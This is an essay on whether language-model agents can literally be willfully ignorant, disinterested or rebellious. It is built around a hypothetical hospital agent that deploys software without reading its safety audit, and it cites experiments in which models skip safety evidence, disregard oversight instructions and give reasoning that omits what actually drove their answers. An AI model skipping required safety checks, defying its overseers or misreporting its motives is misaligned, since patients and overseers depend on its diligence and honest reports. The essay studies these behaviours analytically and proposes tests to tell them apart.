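# Whether AI systems can have attitudes such as willful ignorance, disinterest or rebelliousness

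## What it means to ascribe an attitude to a language model

A large language model is a computer program trained on large amounts of text to produce more text. Companies now also run these models as agents, which browse the web, execute code and finish long tasks with little supervision. When a model leaves a relevant document unread, cuts a tedious job short, or carries on after an order to stop, the people who work with it say what they would say of a colleague, that it did not want to know, did not care, or was rebelling. Whether such a description can be literally true is partly a question about what a thing must be like to have an attitude at all, and partly a question about evidence, since the same behaviour can have several causes.

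Suppose a hospital assigns an AI agent to deploy a new triage program. The agent has access to a safety audit of the program but deploys the program without opening the audit. One observer calls this willful ignorance, believing the agent suspected bad news and preferred not to know. Another calls it disinterest, believing the agent did not care about patient safety. A third, who knows that hospital rules require checking the audit first, calls it defiance. These are different claims about why the agent did not open the audit, and each is true under different conditions.

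*Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?* (Tafveez, 2026) tested four models from OpenAI and Anthropic in 900 simulated deployments in healthcare, fraud detection, content moderation, cybersecurity and drug discovery. Each "choice" was a word in the model's output, INSPECT or SKIP, with a few sentences of justification. A successful launch earned 100 points, a failure after launch lost 150, and a halt earned nothing. In most scenarios, inspecting the evidence deducted between 0 and 60 points. When the prompt offered a named safety report directly, Claude Opus 4.8 inspected in 96.3% of runs and OpenAI's o3 in 48.3%.

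### Attitudes, dispositions and traits

An attitude is a mental stance towards something, such as believing it, wanting it, caring about it or rejecting it. Philosophers have worked mostly on propositional attitudes, whose object is a claim or a state of affairs, such as the belief that the audit is clean or the wish that it be clean. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes* divides them into belief-like and desire-like attitudes by their direction of fit: a belief is false if it does not match the world, while a desire is unsatisfied until the world matches it. To be willfully ignorant, the hospital's agent would need both kinds of attitude, a suspicion about what the audit contains and a wish not to have it confirmed. The same entry distinguishes standing attitudes from occurrent ones. Someone may want for months to propose marriage but seldom think about it.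 Similarly, an agent that is silent about safety on one occasion may still have a standing concern for it, if the agent can have concerns.

A disposition is a tendency to behave in a certain way in certain conditions, whatever causes it. Glass has a disposition to break when struck, even though it has no desire to break. In *Intelligent capacities in artificial systems*, Kasirzadeh and McGeer distinguish a disposition's strength (how probable the behaviour is when the conditions hold) from its robustness (how wide a range of conditions produces the behaviour). A dog that sits almost every time its master speaks, but ignores everyone else, has a strong disposition to sit that is not very robust. They add that some structure in the thing itself accounts for the disposition, such as the molecular structure of a vase or the neural structure of a dog.

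The figure for o3 measures a disposition of this kind. The model skips about half the time under Tafveez's conditions, and that rate could come from dread of the finding, indifference to patients, a calculation about points or a quirk of training. Some philosophers hold that having a belief or desire is just having a set of dispositions. Even on their view, the set would have to include much more than a tendency to leave one file unopened. A person who does not want to know about the audit, for example, will also change the subject when a colleague brings it up and will be slow to ask why the last launch went wrong.

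Ascribing a character trait requires still more, because a trait is a lasting disposition that shows across varied situations and that the agent's beliefs and values usually explain. One bad deployment is therefore not enough evidence to call a model rebellious in this sense.

### Where a model's behaviour comes from

A language model is first trained to predict text by assigning probabilities to what might come next in a passage. Post-training then shapes it into an assistant that answers questions, follows instructions and declines some requests. This second stage can change how people respond to a model without adding much to its abilities. In *Three frameworks for AI mentality*, Shevlin (2026) notes that the model underlying ChatGPT was no major advance on its predecessors, and attributes much of ChatGPT's impact to its tuning for conversation and its wide release. The character a model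 produces in a conversation is its persona. By default this is a helpful assistant, but a prompt can produce a different one, such as a pirate or a weary engineer. Whether an attitude would belong to the persona or to the underlying model is disputed.

*Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent as a language model plus a harness, the ordinary code that assembles prompts, calls outside tools, stores intermediate results and feeds them back to the model in a loop. The hospital's agent opens the audit only if the model writes the right command and the harness carries it out. The audit may therefore go unread because of the harness, which is a poor candidate for having an attitude.

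Many models also write out a chain of thought, a stretch of reasoning text, before they answer, but this text can omit what influenced the answer. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025), a critique by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, describes an experiment in which testers slipped hints about the answer into exam questions. The models frequently switched to the hinted answer, but their reasoning text mentioned the hint in only 20–30% of cases. Tafveez found a similar mismatch in the short justifications that models gave for each choice. They often cited the probability of a problem, although changing that probability had little effect on what they did. Changing how the prompt framed the evidence could reverse a close decision, yet the justifications largely left this out. A sentence such as "the audit is not worth its cost" is therefore behaviour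 that itself needs explaining, and not necessarily an accurate report of the model's motive.

### How readily people ascribe mental states

Chen, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, surveyed 470 adults in the United States in November 2024, excluding people with specialised knowledge of AI or computer science. Participants rated on seven-point scales how far language models possess each of 40 mental capacities. Cognitive capacities such as reasoning and remembering averaged 4.60. Those the researchers labelled emotional, which averaged 1.75, included having intentions and holding beliefs, both of which an attitude would require. Bodily capacities averaged 1.12.

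Before the survey, most participants watched a video of under five minutes that presented language models as machines, tools or companions. Those who saw the companion version gave average ratings of 5.00 for cognitive capacities and 2.15 for emotional ones, compared with 4.47 and 1.62 among everyone else. The difference remained when the researchers excluded the five capacities the video had touched on, and a second study in August 2025, with 604 people and a shorter list of capacities, reproduced the effect. Since the models were the same for every group, the half-point rise reflects a change in the participants, which is the main reason such ratings are weak evidence about chatbots.

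There is also reason to expect people to err by attributing too much mind to language models. In *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) propose the term linguistic pareidolia, by analogy with seeing faces in clouds. Fluent, responsive, self-referring language gives the impression of a mind whether or not there is evidence for one. Shevlin points out that developers have deliberately made their systems more humanlike in conversation, so the impression is partly a product of design. Freire and colleagues acknowledge that this does not make every ascription false.

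### Five rival explanations

Summerfield and colleagues base their warning on attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes human language. The chimpanzee Nim produced long strings of signs, which his trainers at first took for sentences. Herbert Terrace, who ran the project, reviewed the recordings and found that the trainers had been cueing Nim without noticing. He also asked whether the apes had merely learned that a flurry of signs brought food or tickles sooner. Most others in the field had not stated what they would expect to see if a more mundane explanation were true, so they had never tested one. The unread audit has at least five more mundane explanations, and several may be true at once.

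The agent may have been unable to do better. Perhaps it could not read the file's format, or the mention of the audit had dropped out of the text it was working from. Cognitive scientists distinguish competence, an underlying capacity, from performance, its expression on a given occasion. Van Duijn and colleagues apply this distinction to models, whose results can depend on a prompt's format or length. One can test for incapacity by ordering the agent to open the audit and report what it contains. If it does this reliably in the same set-up, incapacity is no longer a good explanation of the omission. If it fails, the omission gives no reason yet to ascribe an attitude.

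Instructions can also be ambiguous or contradictory. "Deploy by noon" may not make clear whether the audit is a precondition or background reading. In one test that Summerfield and colleagues discuss, the model was prompted to achieve its goal at all costs and told that nothing else mattered, but it then discovered that its developers wanted something different. A model that presses on in such a test has arguably obeyed the more emphatic instruction. The tester should therefore state which instruction has priority, confirm that the model can restate it correctly, and run the case again. If the model omitted a step because it misread the instructions, it should no longer do so. This check is essential before accusing a model of defiance, because an agent cannot defy an order that it took to mean something else.

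An agent can leave an audit unread through ordinary expected-value reasoning, without any aversion to its contents. With Tafveez's payoffs, suppose *p* is the probability of a serious fault and *c* is the number of points deducted for inspecting. For simplicity, assume that a fault always makes the launch fail and that the audit always reveals it. Skipping the audit then yields 100(1 − *p*) − 150*p* points on average, while inspecting, and halting the launch if there is a fault, yields 100(1 − *p*) − *c*. Inspecting is better when *c* is below 150*p*, which is 15 points if the chance of a fault is 10% and 105 points if it is 70%. An agent that considers only points will skip a 30-point audit in the first case and read it in the second.

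A tester can separate this from willful ignorance by deducting no points for the audit. An agent that skipped it only to save points then has no reason to skip, while one that would rather not know still does. When Tafveez removed the deduction in selected cases where models had skipped, between 91% and 100% of the choices changed to INSPECT, depending on the model. The selection favoured cases in which the deduction could matter, so the result shows that it can determine the choice, but not how often it does. The models also didn't follow the cost-benefit calculation closely. Raising the stated probability from 10% to 70% changed the inspection rate by at most 21 percentage points, although the calculation above would reverse the decision at deductions of 30 and 60. Those averages, however, include scenarios where the possible fault was negligible. The cost-benefit explanation is an alternative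 to attitudes such as willful ignorance, but it still assumes an agent that expects some outcomes and prefers others. Whether a language model literally does so is a question for theories of belief and desire.

A trained habit is a response that training has tied to a cue. If post-training rewarded finished tasks, a model might go straight to the last step whenever a prompt looks like a deployment job, much as Kasirzadeh and McGeer's dog responds to one voice. A habit should depend on the cue and very little on the stakes. In Tafveez's experiment, o3 inspected 15% of the time when the possible problem was negligible and 89% when it was severe, which counts against a blind habit of skipping inspection. It does not exclude a subtler habit, since the model was told about the severity in words, and training may have linked alarming words to caution. A tester could describe a grave danger in bland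 language and a trivial one in alarming language, and see whether the behaviour follows the danger or the wording.

Finally, the model may be playing a part. A prompt with an impatient manager and a looming deadline resembles many stories in which somebody cuts a corner, and a system that learned from such stories may supply the character that fits the scene. One can test this by changing the persona, or removing the drama from the prompt, while keeping the decision the same. If the corner-cutting comes and goes with the character, it is best attributed to the role. Shevlin considers role-play incomplete as an explanation because it normally presupposes a player, and an actor who plays a careless engineer has beliefs and aims of their own. Showing that the carelessness belongs to the role therefore doesn't settle whether the player has attitudes of its own.

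### Three levels of evidence

All of these tests examine a model at what van Duijn and colleagues call the behavioural level, using only what can be observed from the outside. Van Duijn and colleagues also describe a representational level, which concerns the information that a model's internal activity encodes, and a mechanistic level, which concerns whether the model uses that information. Behavioural tests work on any system, including those whose makers keep the internals secret, but different processes can produce the same answer. At the representational level, researchers usually train a probe, a small classifier that tries to predict a given property from the model's activations. At the mechanistic level, they alter the activations and check whether the output changes accordingly.

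The clearest example in their survey is a small network that learned only to predict legal moves in the board game Othello, without ever seeing a board. Researchers used probes to recover the positions of the pieces from its activations, and when they edited this internal board, the network predicted moves that were legal on the edited version. The editing is stronger evidence than the probes alone, because a powerful enough probe may compute the answer itself, and information that a probe can find may play no part in what the model does.

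For the hospital's agent, researchers would use a probe to find an internal state that encodes "this audit probably contains bad news", then intervene to strengthen it. A cautious agent should then open the audit more often, while an agent that did not want to know should open it less often. None of the five rival explanations obviously predicts the second result. Such experiments need access to a model's internals, and those done outside the companies that build the largest models have mostly used small networks and narrow tasks. Van Duijn and colleagues found that evidence at these two inner levels is mostly absent for models working as agents.

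## What each of the three attitudes requires

Philosophers have analysed willful ignorance closely, partly because criminal courts use the idea against defendants who arranged not to know that they were breaking the law. They have no equally settled analysis of disinterest or rebelliousness, so the conditions for those two have to come from related work on caring, truthfulness and authority.

### Willful ignorance

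The standard example of willful ignorance comes from the memoirs of Albert Speer, Hitler's minister of armaments. Speer writes that his friend Karl Hanke, after visiting a concentration camp, advised him never to accept an invitation to inspect one. Speer says he questioned neither Hanke nor anyone else because he did not want to know what was happening there. Lynch (2016), in *Willful Ignorance and Self-Deception*, accepts this account for the sake of argument, but notes that people dispute how little Speer knew. Lynch adds an invented patient, Burke, whose new symptoms could come from a harmless condition or from an incurable and mostly fatal disease. Burke avoids the doctor because he would rather not know if he has the disease.

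From such cases Lynch arrives at six conditions, which he takes to be individually necessary and jointly sufficient. An agent is willfully ignorant of *p* (say, that the hospital's triage program has a serious fault) if and only if:

1. *p* is true.
2. The agent has a warranted suspicion that *p*.
3. The agent knows of something it could do, or stop doing, that would settle whether *p*.
4. This would not be exorbitantly demanding, either on the one occasion or as a regular practice.
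5. The agent avoids finding out because it does not want to know that *p*.
6. The agent should know that *p*, or arguably should.

Lynch requires *p* to be true because one can be ignorant only of truths. Oddly, this means that if the audit turns out to be clean, the hospital's agent was not willfully ignorant of a fault, even though its state of mind may have been the same as if the program had been faulty. Someone who wants to learn about the agent's mind can plant a fault to meet this condition and concentrate on the other conditions.

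Lynch argues that willful ignorance requires suspicion, rather than a stronger or weaker state. If Speer had known or truly believed that the camps were places of mass murder, he would not have been ignorant of it. If he had been confident that they were not, he would have had nothing to avoid, since avoiding an answer means being aware that one lacks it and deliberately remaining without it. The suspicion also needs proper grounds. Lynch imagines a hypochondriac Burke who begins to fear the disease after visiting a fortune-teller and reading an alarming article. He happens to have it, but nobody would expect a person to see a doctor for those reasons. The hospital's agent would also need a particular sign of trouble, such as a failed test in the deployment log. A remark in its reasoning text that software often has bugs is too general to show a suspicion about this program.

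The agent must also know of a step that would settle the matter, and it must be reasonable to expect the agent to take it. Speer's rank would have made an inquiry easy. But if a test for the disease would cost a poor and uninsured Burke all his savings, Lynch would not call him willfully ignorant for going without it, even if he would also have refused a test he could afford. Lynch tentatively extends this limit to whole kinds of action. A shopper called Farrell wonders whether a nasty corporation makes his toothbrush. He could easily find out online, but a duty to check this product would imply a duty to check the many others he buys. An AI agent with access to ten thousand hospital documents is in Farrell's position with most of them. But it can reasonably be expected to read the safety audit of a program it is about to deploy, because reading one such file before each launch takes little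 work.

A person may decently avoid some truths. Lynch describes a father whose daughter was murdered and who stays out of court while harrowing details of the crime come out, because hearing them would break him. It seems wrong to call him willfully ignorant, since nobody would insist that he ought to hear them. In support, Lynch says that people speak of willful cruelty and willful neglect but never of willful kindness. In the hospital example, the rule about checking audits supplies the "should", although whether a machine can itself have a duty depends on one's theory of agency.

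The motive is the hardest part to establish from outside. By his own account, Speer feared discovering something that might have made him change course. Lynch contrasts him with a boss who presses his subordinates for results and lets them understand that he does not want to hear about it if they break the law. The boss may not care whether they break it, because he wants only to be able to deny knowing. Not wanting to know that *p* is therefore different from not wanting *p* to be true. If the truth reached them anyway, Speer might have changed course, while the boss might lose his excuse but carry on. Similarly, if a tester pastes the audit's findings into the agent's prompt, an agent with Speer's motive should hesitate to deploy, but one with the boss's motive may deploy as before.

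Willful ignorance differs from negligence and self-deception. A negligent person lacks this motive. For example, a doctor who damages a premature baby's eyesight because he has not kept up with his medical journal ought to have known better, but he never wanted to be ignorant. In self-deception, someone meets the unwelcome evidence and explains it away instead of avoiding it. Lynch suggests that Speer would have been deceiving himself if he had persuaded himself that Hanke was easily shocked. Similarly, an agent that opens the audit and then argues its findings away may be engaged in motivated reasoning, but it is not willfully ignorant of what the audit contains.

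### Wider notions of chosen ignorance

Wieland (2016), in *Willful Ignorance*, objects that the suspicion requirement exempts the wrong people. Consumers who care about working conditions often suspect that a product was made in conditions close to slavery, while consumers who do not care typically suspect nothing. On Lynch's analysis, only the concerned consumers could be willfully ignorant, although both groups could check equally easily. Wieland asks instead whether the agent fails to consider a fact because it is inconvenient. A fact may be inconvenient because it threatens something the agent wants to keep doing, damages the agent's image, or reveals wrongdoing by someone the agent cares about. A man who never answers the phone because he dislikes phone calls is not willfully ignorant of a caller's bad news, since he did not miss the news because it was inconvenient.

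On this account, a language model would not need a suspicion to be willfully ignorant, which removes one obstacle. However, the causal link is difficult to test, and Wieland does not analyse it further. A tester would have to vary how inconvenient the audit's contents are likely to be, hold everything else fixed, and see whether the agent looks at the audit less often as the inconvenience grows. The contents would also have to be inconvenient for the agent and not only for the hospital. Lynch can fairly reply that the careless consumers did not choose their ignorance, so it is not willful. His stricter condition is also more useful for diagnosis, because the suspicion distinguishes an agent that avoids the audit from one that overlooked it.

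In *Knowing Better*, Freedman (2024) reserves "willful" for people with some inkling of the truth. She separately defines motivated ignorance as a lack of true beliefs that benefits people as members of a dominant social group, at the expense of others. Her defining case, taken from the philosopher Charles Mills, is white people's ignorance about racial injustice, including the causes of Black poverty in the United States. Some of them have an inkling of the truth and avoid it, while others have never considered the question, which Freedman calls deep ignorance. She considers deep ignorance motivated too, because their privilege gives them a reason not to know, even if they are unaware of it. She holds them culpable if an ordinary effort would have informed them, because their advantages come with harm to other people.

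Freedman's idea applies to an AI agent only by analogy. Suppose post-training rewarded finished launches and never rewarded opening an audit. The agent might then skip the audit without suspecting what it contains, in a situation where ignorance is beneficial. But the incentive would have operated during training, and the hospital or the developer would get most of the benefit. One could criticise that arrangement, and the people responsible for it, without attributing any wish to the agent.

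Psychologists also have a more neutral concept, deliberate ignorance, which Ralph Hertwig and Christoph Engel define as a conscious choice, by an individual or a group, not to seek or not to use information. Their definition requires neither a suspicion nor a duty to find out, and the choice may be wise. Kornhauser, in *Reflections on Deliberate Ignorance*, gives the example of a drug trial in which the experimenter keeps doctors and patients from learning who received the drug, so that the knowledge cannot distort the results. The experimenter chooses ignorance for other people, and an engineer who wrote a harness that never passed audits to the model would similarly have chosen it for the model.

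Kornhauser also asks what counts as choosing ignorance. A student who fills her timetable with psychology, economics and political science will learn no physics, but it is unclear whether she has chosen to be ignorant of it, especially if she never considered studying it. The hospital's agent may likewise have spent its effort configuring servers without ever considering the audit. Unlike Lynch's definition, Hertwig and Engel's includes not using information, so it also covers an agent that reads the audit and disregards it.

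Legal tests often require less than Lynch does. Simons (2022) points out that neither the Model Penal Code, an influential template for American criminal law, nor the appeal court decision in *United States v. Heredia* requires proof that the defendant deliberately avoided the truth. Hellman (2009), in *Willfully Blind for Good Reason*, would set motive aside and ask whether the decision to remain ignorant was justified. She argues that lawyers and doctors can be justified in cultivating ignorance about whether a client or patient is telling the truth. These are sensible questions for a court, but answering them need not reveal what the defendant wanted. The same would be true of a legal test applied to AI agents.

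Ordinary observers, by contrast, infer a lot about a person's state of mind from a refusal to look. Kirfel, Gerstenberg and Zultan (2025), in *A framework for blaming willful ignorance*, review experiments in which people concluded that the ignorant person had suspected the harm, would have acted the same way if informed, and cared little about others. In one experiment, participants thought a chief executive more likely to have launched a harmful product even if he had known its effects when he had chosen to remain ignorant of them. People assigned less blame when finding out was burdensome, presumably because the burden gave the person another reason not to look. The inference that the person would have gone ahead anyway is a poor fit for Speer, who avoided the truth because it might have stopped him. It fits the boss better, and it would fit someone who simply did not care just as well.

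### Disinterest

In one more version of Lynch's example, Burke is so depressed that he cannot take an interest in anything. He notices his symptoms and suspects something serious, but stays at home because he does not care whether he has the disease. Lynch denies that this Burke is willfully ignorant, because he is not avoiding the doctor and could not be bothered to resist if his wife insisted that he go. Lynch draws here on the legal philosopher Douglas Husak, who held that mere laziness, stupidity or lack of curiosity cannot be what keeps a willfully ignorant person from the facts. Two of the observers at the hospital therefore cannot both be right, since one says the agent left the audit closed because it did not want to know and the other says it did not care whether it knew.

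The wife's insistence suggests a way to tell willful ignorance from disinterest. A colleague could offer to send the agent a summary of the audit, with no work required of the agent. An agent that did not want to know should decline the summary or find a reason to postpone it. An agent that did not care should accept it and then deploy the program just as it would have without it.

The two explanations conflict only if they concern the same thing. Lynch's boss does not care whether his staff break the law, but he cares very much about not hearing of it. An AI agent could be indifferent to patients and still avoid the audit, for example because opening it would require the agent to file a report that delayed the launch. "It did not care about patients" and "it did not want to know" would then both be true, but the second would explain why the agent left the audit unopened.

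To be disinterested in something, one must be capable of caring but not care about it. A surgeon who thinks only of his reputation is disinterested in his patients in this sense. A stone doesn't qualify, because it cannot care about anything. Aversion differs from disinterest because it is a strong attitude towards its object. Someone who cannot bear to think about hospitals, for example, will take trouble to stay away from them.

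The philosopher John Haugeland thought that computers, like a stone, lack the capacity to care. In *Understanding Natural Language* (1979), he wrote that the trouble with artificial intelligence is that computers "don't give a damn". He argued that ordinary stories often depend on matters such as guilt, folly and self-respect, and that only a being with something at stake in its own life can really understand them. If Haugeland is right, it is a mistake to call the hospital's agent disinterested in patients, because that implies a capacity to care that it does not have.

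Language models now summarise and explain such stories fluently, which challenges one part of Haugeland's argument. Either this skill does not depend on caring, or the models have something that plays the same role. A defender of Haugeland can answer that producing apt text is not the same as understanding. That answer protects the claim about understanding, but it also means that fluent language can't show whether a machine cares, so we need to ask what caring consists in.

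In *The Importance of What We Care About* (1982), Harry Frankfurt argues that a person who cares about something is invested in it, and stands to benefit when it does well and lose when it does badly. Unlike a desire, which can last only a moment, caring about something requires a person to keep guiding their conduct by it over time.

No analysis of disinterest is as detailed as Lynch's work on willful ignorance, so the following conditions combine Frankfurt's account, Haugeland's challenge and the case of the depressed Burke. The agent must care about something, meaning that it continues to guide its conduct by how that thing fares. It must understand the matter to which it is supposedly indifferent, including what depends on that matter. The matter must not affect the agent's conduct for the matter's own sake, even when attending to it would require no effort or sacrifice. Finally, the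 agent must not be avoiding the matter. The depressed Burke, as Lynch describes him, does not meet the first condition because his apathy is total. He counts as disinterested only because he is a person who could care about things and has lost the ability through illness.

In the selected cases, the models in Tafveez's experiment mostly opened the audit once inspecting it carried no penalty. This is some evidence against indifference, but it is limited because the models could also gain points by inspecting. A better test would check whether an agent still opened the audit when harm to patients didn't affect its score.

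Frankfurt also described indifference to the truth. In *On Bullshit* (1986), he contrasted the liar, who has to keep track of the truth to lead people away from it, with the bullshitter, who does not care whether what he says is true. Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater apply this idea to language models in *ChatGPT is Bullshit* (2024). They define soft bullshit as speech or text that shows no concern for truth, and hard bullshit as the kind that also involves an attempt to mislead the audience about what the speaker is trying to do. They argue that ChatGPT produces at least the soft kind, because its makers designed it to generate humanlike text, which can be convincing without being true. Whether it also produces the hard kind depends on whether it can have intentions.

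Sarah Fisher (2024) accepts part of this in *Large Language Models and Their Big Bullshit Potential*. She argues that a model can bullshit when it answers a factual question without first assessing whether the answer is true. But a model with appropriate guardrails need not do this, and a model's tendency to bullshit depends on its make-up, as a human speaker's does. The question therefore has to be asked of each model separately, and researchers have since tried to answer it with a numerical index. Even a model that Hicks, Humphries and Slater describe correctly might not be disinterested. A stopped clock shows a time without any regard for what the time is, yet it has no attitude. For a model's disregard of truth to be an attitude, the model would have to care about something else, such as the user's approval.

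An AI could also investigate something without being interested in it. *Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, makes this point about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Human curiosity is an emotion that makes discovery pleasurable, but another kind of mind could decide what to investigate by estimating how useful the new information would be. It could learn from past cases that a strange squawking in the bathroom is always worth a look, and that a discoloured patch of ground is worth one only when looking takes little effort. The essay treats boredom the same way. An agent facing many levers with unknown rewards can try some of them and then keep pulling the best, without becoming bored. The essay does not claim that every AI will work like this, and allows that language models may pick up a mixture of motives from training.

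In decision theory, the value of information is the score an agent can expect with the information, minus the best score it can expect without it. With Tafveez's payoffs and the same simplifying assumptions as before, the audit is worth 30 points if the chance of a fault is one in five. Even an agent with no curiosity will open it if doing so takes fewer than 30 points off its score.

Now suppose the agent's score leaves out harm to patients, so a failed launch loses the agent no points. Launching without reading the audit then earns as many points on average as reading it first, so the agent has no reason to open it. This behavior fits the pattern of disinterest in patients, but it is the attitude itself only if the agent's pursuit of points, or of anything else, counts as caring.

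### Rebelliousness

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz's account of authority is a common starting point. In *Practical Reason and Norms* (1975), he describes a soldier whose officer orders him to take a tradesman's van. A friend points out weighty reasons to disobey. The soldier grants that his friend may have a case, but says that it is not for him to act on it, because orders are orders. On Raz's account, an order with authority gives the soldier a reason to act that does not depend on the merits of the act, and it displaces some of the reasons he would otherwise weigh. Raz adds in *The Authority of Law* (1979) that legal systems claim this kind of authority whether or not they are entitled to it. A person can therefore recognise that a regime claims obedience while denying that it deserves obedience.

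People can reject such a claim by giving an order no weight or by treating it as a reason to do the opposite. Robert Paul Wolff describes the first response in *In Defense of Anarchism* (1970). His autonomous person may do what a command says, but never because it was commanded, and will often comply with sensible orders. The psychologist Jack Brehm described a tendency related to the second response in 1966 and called it reactance, proposing that people who feel somebody restricting their freedom come to want the restricted option more. Only the second response is clearly rebelliousness, a disposition to reject directives because they come from an authority that claims obedience.

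The conditions for a rebellious character are again a synthesis, since neither Raz nor Wolff set out to define one. The agent must understand the directive, recognise that it is a directive and not advice, and recognise that the source claims its obedience. It must be able to comply and know that it can. It must reject the directive because it comes from that source. Since rebelliousness is a disposition, the agent should also do this with a range of directives, whatever they demand.

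Roboticists have worked out several good grounds for refusing an order, but none of them meets the last requirement. *"Sorry, I Can't Do That"* (Gordon Briggs and Matthias Scheutz, 2015) lists five things a robot should check before accepting an instruction: whether it knows how to do the task, whether it is physically able, whether its other goals and the timing allow it, whether its social role obliges it to obey this speaker, and whether the act would break a norm. In a demonstration, a small robot standing on a table declines an order to walk forward because there is no support ahead, then walks when the person promises to catch it. A perfectly loyal servant could refuse on any of these grounds. Even refusing a speaker who lacks the right to give the order respects authority, because the refusal depends on correctly identifying who holds that authority.

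Alexandra Coman and David Aha use "rebel" more broadly in *AI Rebel Agents* (2018). They define a rebel agent as one that can oppose others' general attitudes and behaviour, or the goals or plans others assign to it, and they recommend this ability for purposes such as ethics and safety. The robot on the table is a rebel in their sense, although it shows no hostility to being commanded. "Rebel" in a technical paper may therefore describe a useful design feature without implying an attitude.

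One can often distinguish rebelliousness from other explanations for disobedience by keeping an instruction's content the same and changing where it comes from. A rebellious agent may refuse an order but willingly do the same thing when it is only a suggestion. A malfunctioning agent will fail at the task whoever asks for it. An agent with a competing goal will comply once the conflict disappears, just as the robot walks once it is safe. In conscientious refusal, which Raz discusses as conscientious objection, the agent refuses because it believes obeying would be morally wrong. Such an agent should also refuse the same act when a friend suggests it, and should obey the same authority on other matters.

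A refusal can be both conscientious and rebellious. A conscript who finds one order cruel refuses that order, while one who thinks the regime has no right to command anybody refuses all its orders, and is both conscientious and a rebel. Refusing one authority can also be obedience to another. If a developer has told a model to decline a certain request, the model is obeying the developer when it declines, though this may look like defiance to a user who insists.

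The third observer at the hospital called the agent defiant because the rules require checking the audit. The observer knew those rules, but the agent may never have received them. Even if it had, it followed another of the hospital's instructions, to deploy the program. An agent rebelling against the hospital should resist both instructions, so following one and neglecting the other looks more like giving one priority. A tester could present the audit rule as an order from the hospital in some runs and as a colleague's suggestion in others. A forgetful or hurried agent should open the audit more often when the hospital orders it. If the agent opened it less often when ordered, and did the same with unrelated rules, the observer would have grounds for calling it defiant.

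### The conditions applied to the unread audit

A tester could look for the signs below in the hospital's agent. No single sign is enough to establish an attitude, since each attitude requires all of its conditions. The last column gives the most likely explanation for each sign if the agent lacks the attitude.

| Attitude | Condition | Observable sign | Strongest rival explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
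| Willful ignorance | The program has a fault | The tester plants one | None, since this is a fact about the program |
| | The agent has a warranted suspicion of the fault, but neither knows of it nor disbelieves it | It cites a specific warning sign, and rates this program as riskier than similar ones | General caution, learned from text about faulty software |
| | It knows that opening the audit would settle the matter, at reasonable cost | It says what the audit is for, and opens it when ordered to | Oversight: it can open the file but did not notice it this time |
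| | It should know, or arguably should | Its instructions include the rule on audits, and it restates the rule correctly | Ambiguity about whether the rule covers this launch |
| | It avoids the audit because it does not want to know | It skips a free audit, and declines or postpones an effortless summary | A trained habit of going straight to the last step |
| Disinterest | It cares about something | It keeps protecting some outcome across varied tasks, even at a cost | A trained response to familiar cues |
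| | It grasps what a fault would do to patients | It predicts the consequences correctly in unfamiliar cases | Stock phrases about harm that play no part in its choices |
| | Patient safety makes no difference to its conduct | It opens a free audit no more often for grave dangers than for trivial ones | Misreading of how grave the danger is |
| | It is not avoiding the matter | It lets a summary arrive, and deploys as before | Obedience to an instruction to deploy whatever the summary contains |
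| Rebelliousness | It grasps the directive | It describes correctly what would count as following or breaking the rule | Repetition of the rule's wording |
| | It recognises that the hospital claims its obedience | It treats the hospital's orders differently from a stranger's requests | A response to words such as "must" |
| | It is able to comply, and knows it | It opens the audit in the same set-up when nobody has ordered it to | Success that depends on small differences in the prompt |
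| | It rejects the directive because of its source | It follows several rules less often as orders than as suggestions with the same content | Role-play, if the wording of the orders evokes a story about a rebel |

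## Theories of belief, desire and agency applied to language models

The conditions for willful ignorance, disinterest and rebelliousness all involve beliefs and desires. Philosophers disagree about what it is to have a belief or a desire, and so about which evidence is relevant. Some would judge the hospital's agent by its conduct, some would examine the model's internal states, and others would deny that anything unconscious can suspect or want. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) argues that well-informed people reach opposite conclusions about the same system because of such assumptions, which researchers often leave unstated.

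### Interpretationism

One can predict a chess computer's next move by ignoring its circuits and asking what a player who knew the position and wanted to win would do. Daniel Dennett called this the intentional stance. In *True Believers* (1981), he argued that a system has beliefs and desires if its behaviour is reliably and extensively predictable in this way, and that there is nothing more to having them. Donald Davidson reached a similar position by thinking about translation. In *Radical Interpretation* (1973), he argued that an interpreter who doesn't know a stranger's language can make progress only by assuming that most of the stranger's beliefs are true and consistent. Both philosophers hold that beliefs and desires explain behaviour only together. For example, an agent's suspicion that a triage program has a fault doesn't explain what the agent does unless we also know what the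 agent wants.

Interpretationism is the view that a system has beliefs and desires if ascribing them explains its behaviour well. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, say that a good explanation should predict accurately, cover many circumstances that can be specified independently, and make its predictions easy to derive. "The apple fell because it wanted to" fails because nobody can say independently when an apple wants to fall. "She bought coffee because she wanted some" does better, since it also predicts that she will stop after a few cups and may want more tomorrow. Physics might in principle predict her behaviour more accurately, but nobody could do the calculation.

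The claim that the hospital's agent suspected a fault and did not want it confirmed predicts that the agent will also decline a summary of the audit and put off a colleague who asks about it. If it does, and no rival explanation predicts its conduct as well, an interpretationist will conclude that it was avoiding the news, and will see no further question about whether it "really" was. Other theorists treat the defeat of rival explanations as evidence for an attitude, whereas an interpretationist thinks it makes the ascription true. The models in Tafveez's experiment mostly opened the audit once they could do so without losing points, so "it wanted to save points" is the better ascription for them.

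Lederman and Mahowald begin their argument that models may have attitudes with a rival view, which they call bibliotechnism. The psychologist Alison Gopnik has compared language models to libraries and printing presses, which pass on what people have written without contributing new ideas. On this view, a model's text has meaning only because human text did, just as a photocopied page about Shakespeare refers to Shakespeare because the original page does. Lederman and Mahowald think this view can explain the meaning even of sentences nobody has written before, provided the process producing them is sensitive to whether the human text made sense.

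New names are harder to explain. When asked to choose a historical figure, invent a new name for that person and state some facts, GPT-4 described "Marion Starlight", who took part in the French Revolution, was involved in the Committee of Public Safety and was executed in the Thermidorian Reaction. The name apparently refers to Robespierre, although no human author had used it for him. A model could also draw a new picture with keyboard characters and name its parts, which did not exist until the model produced them.

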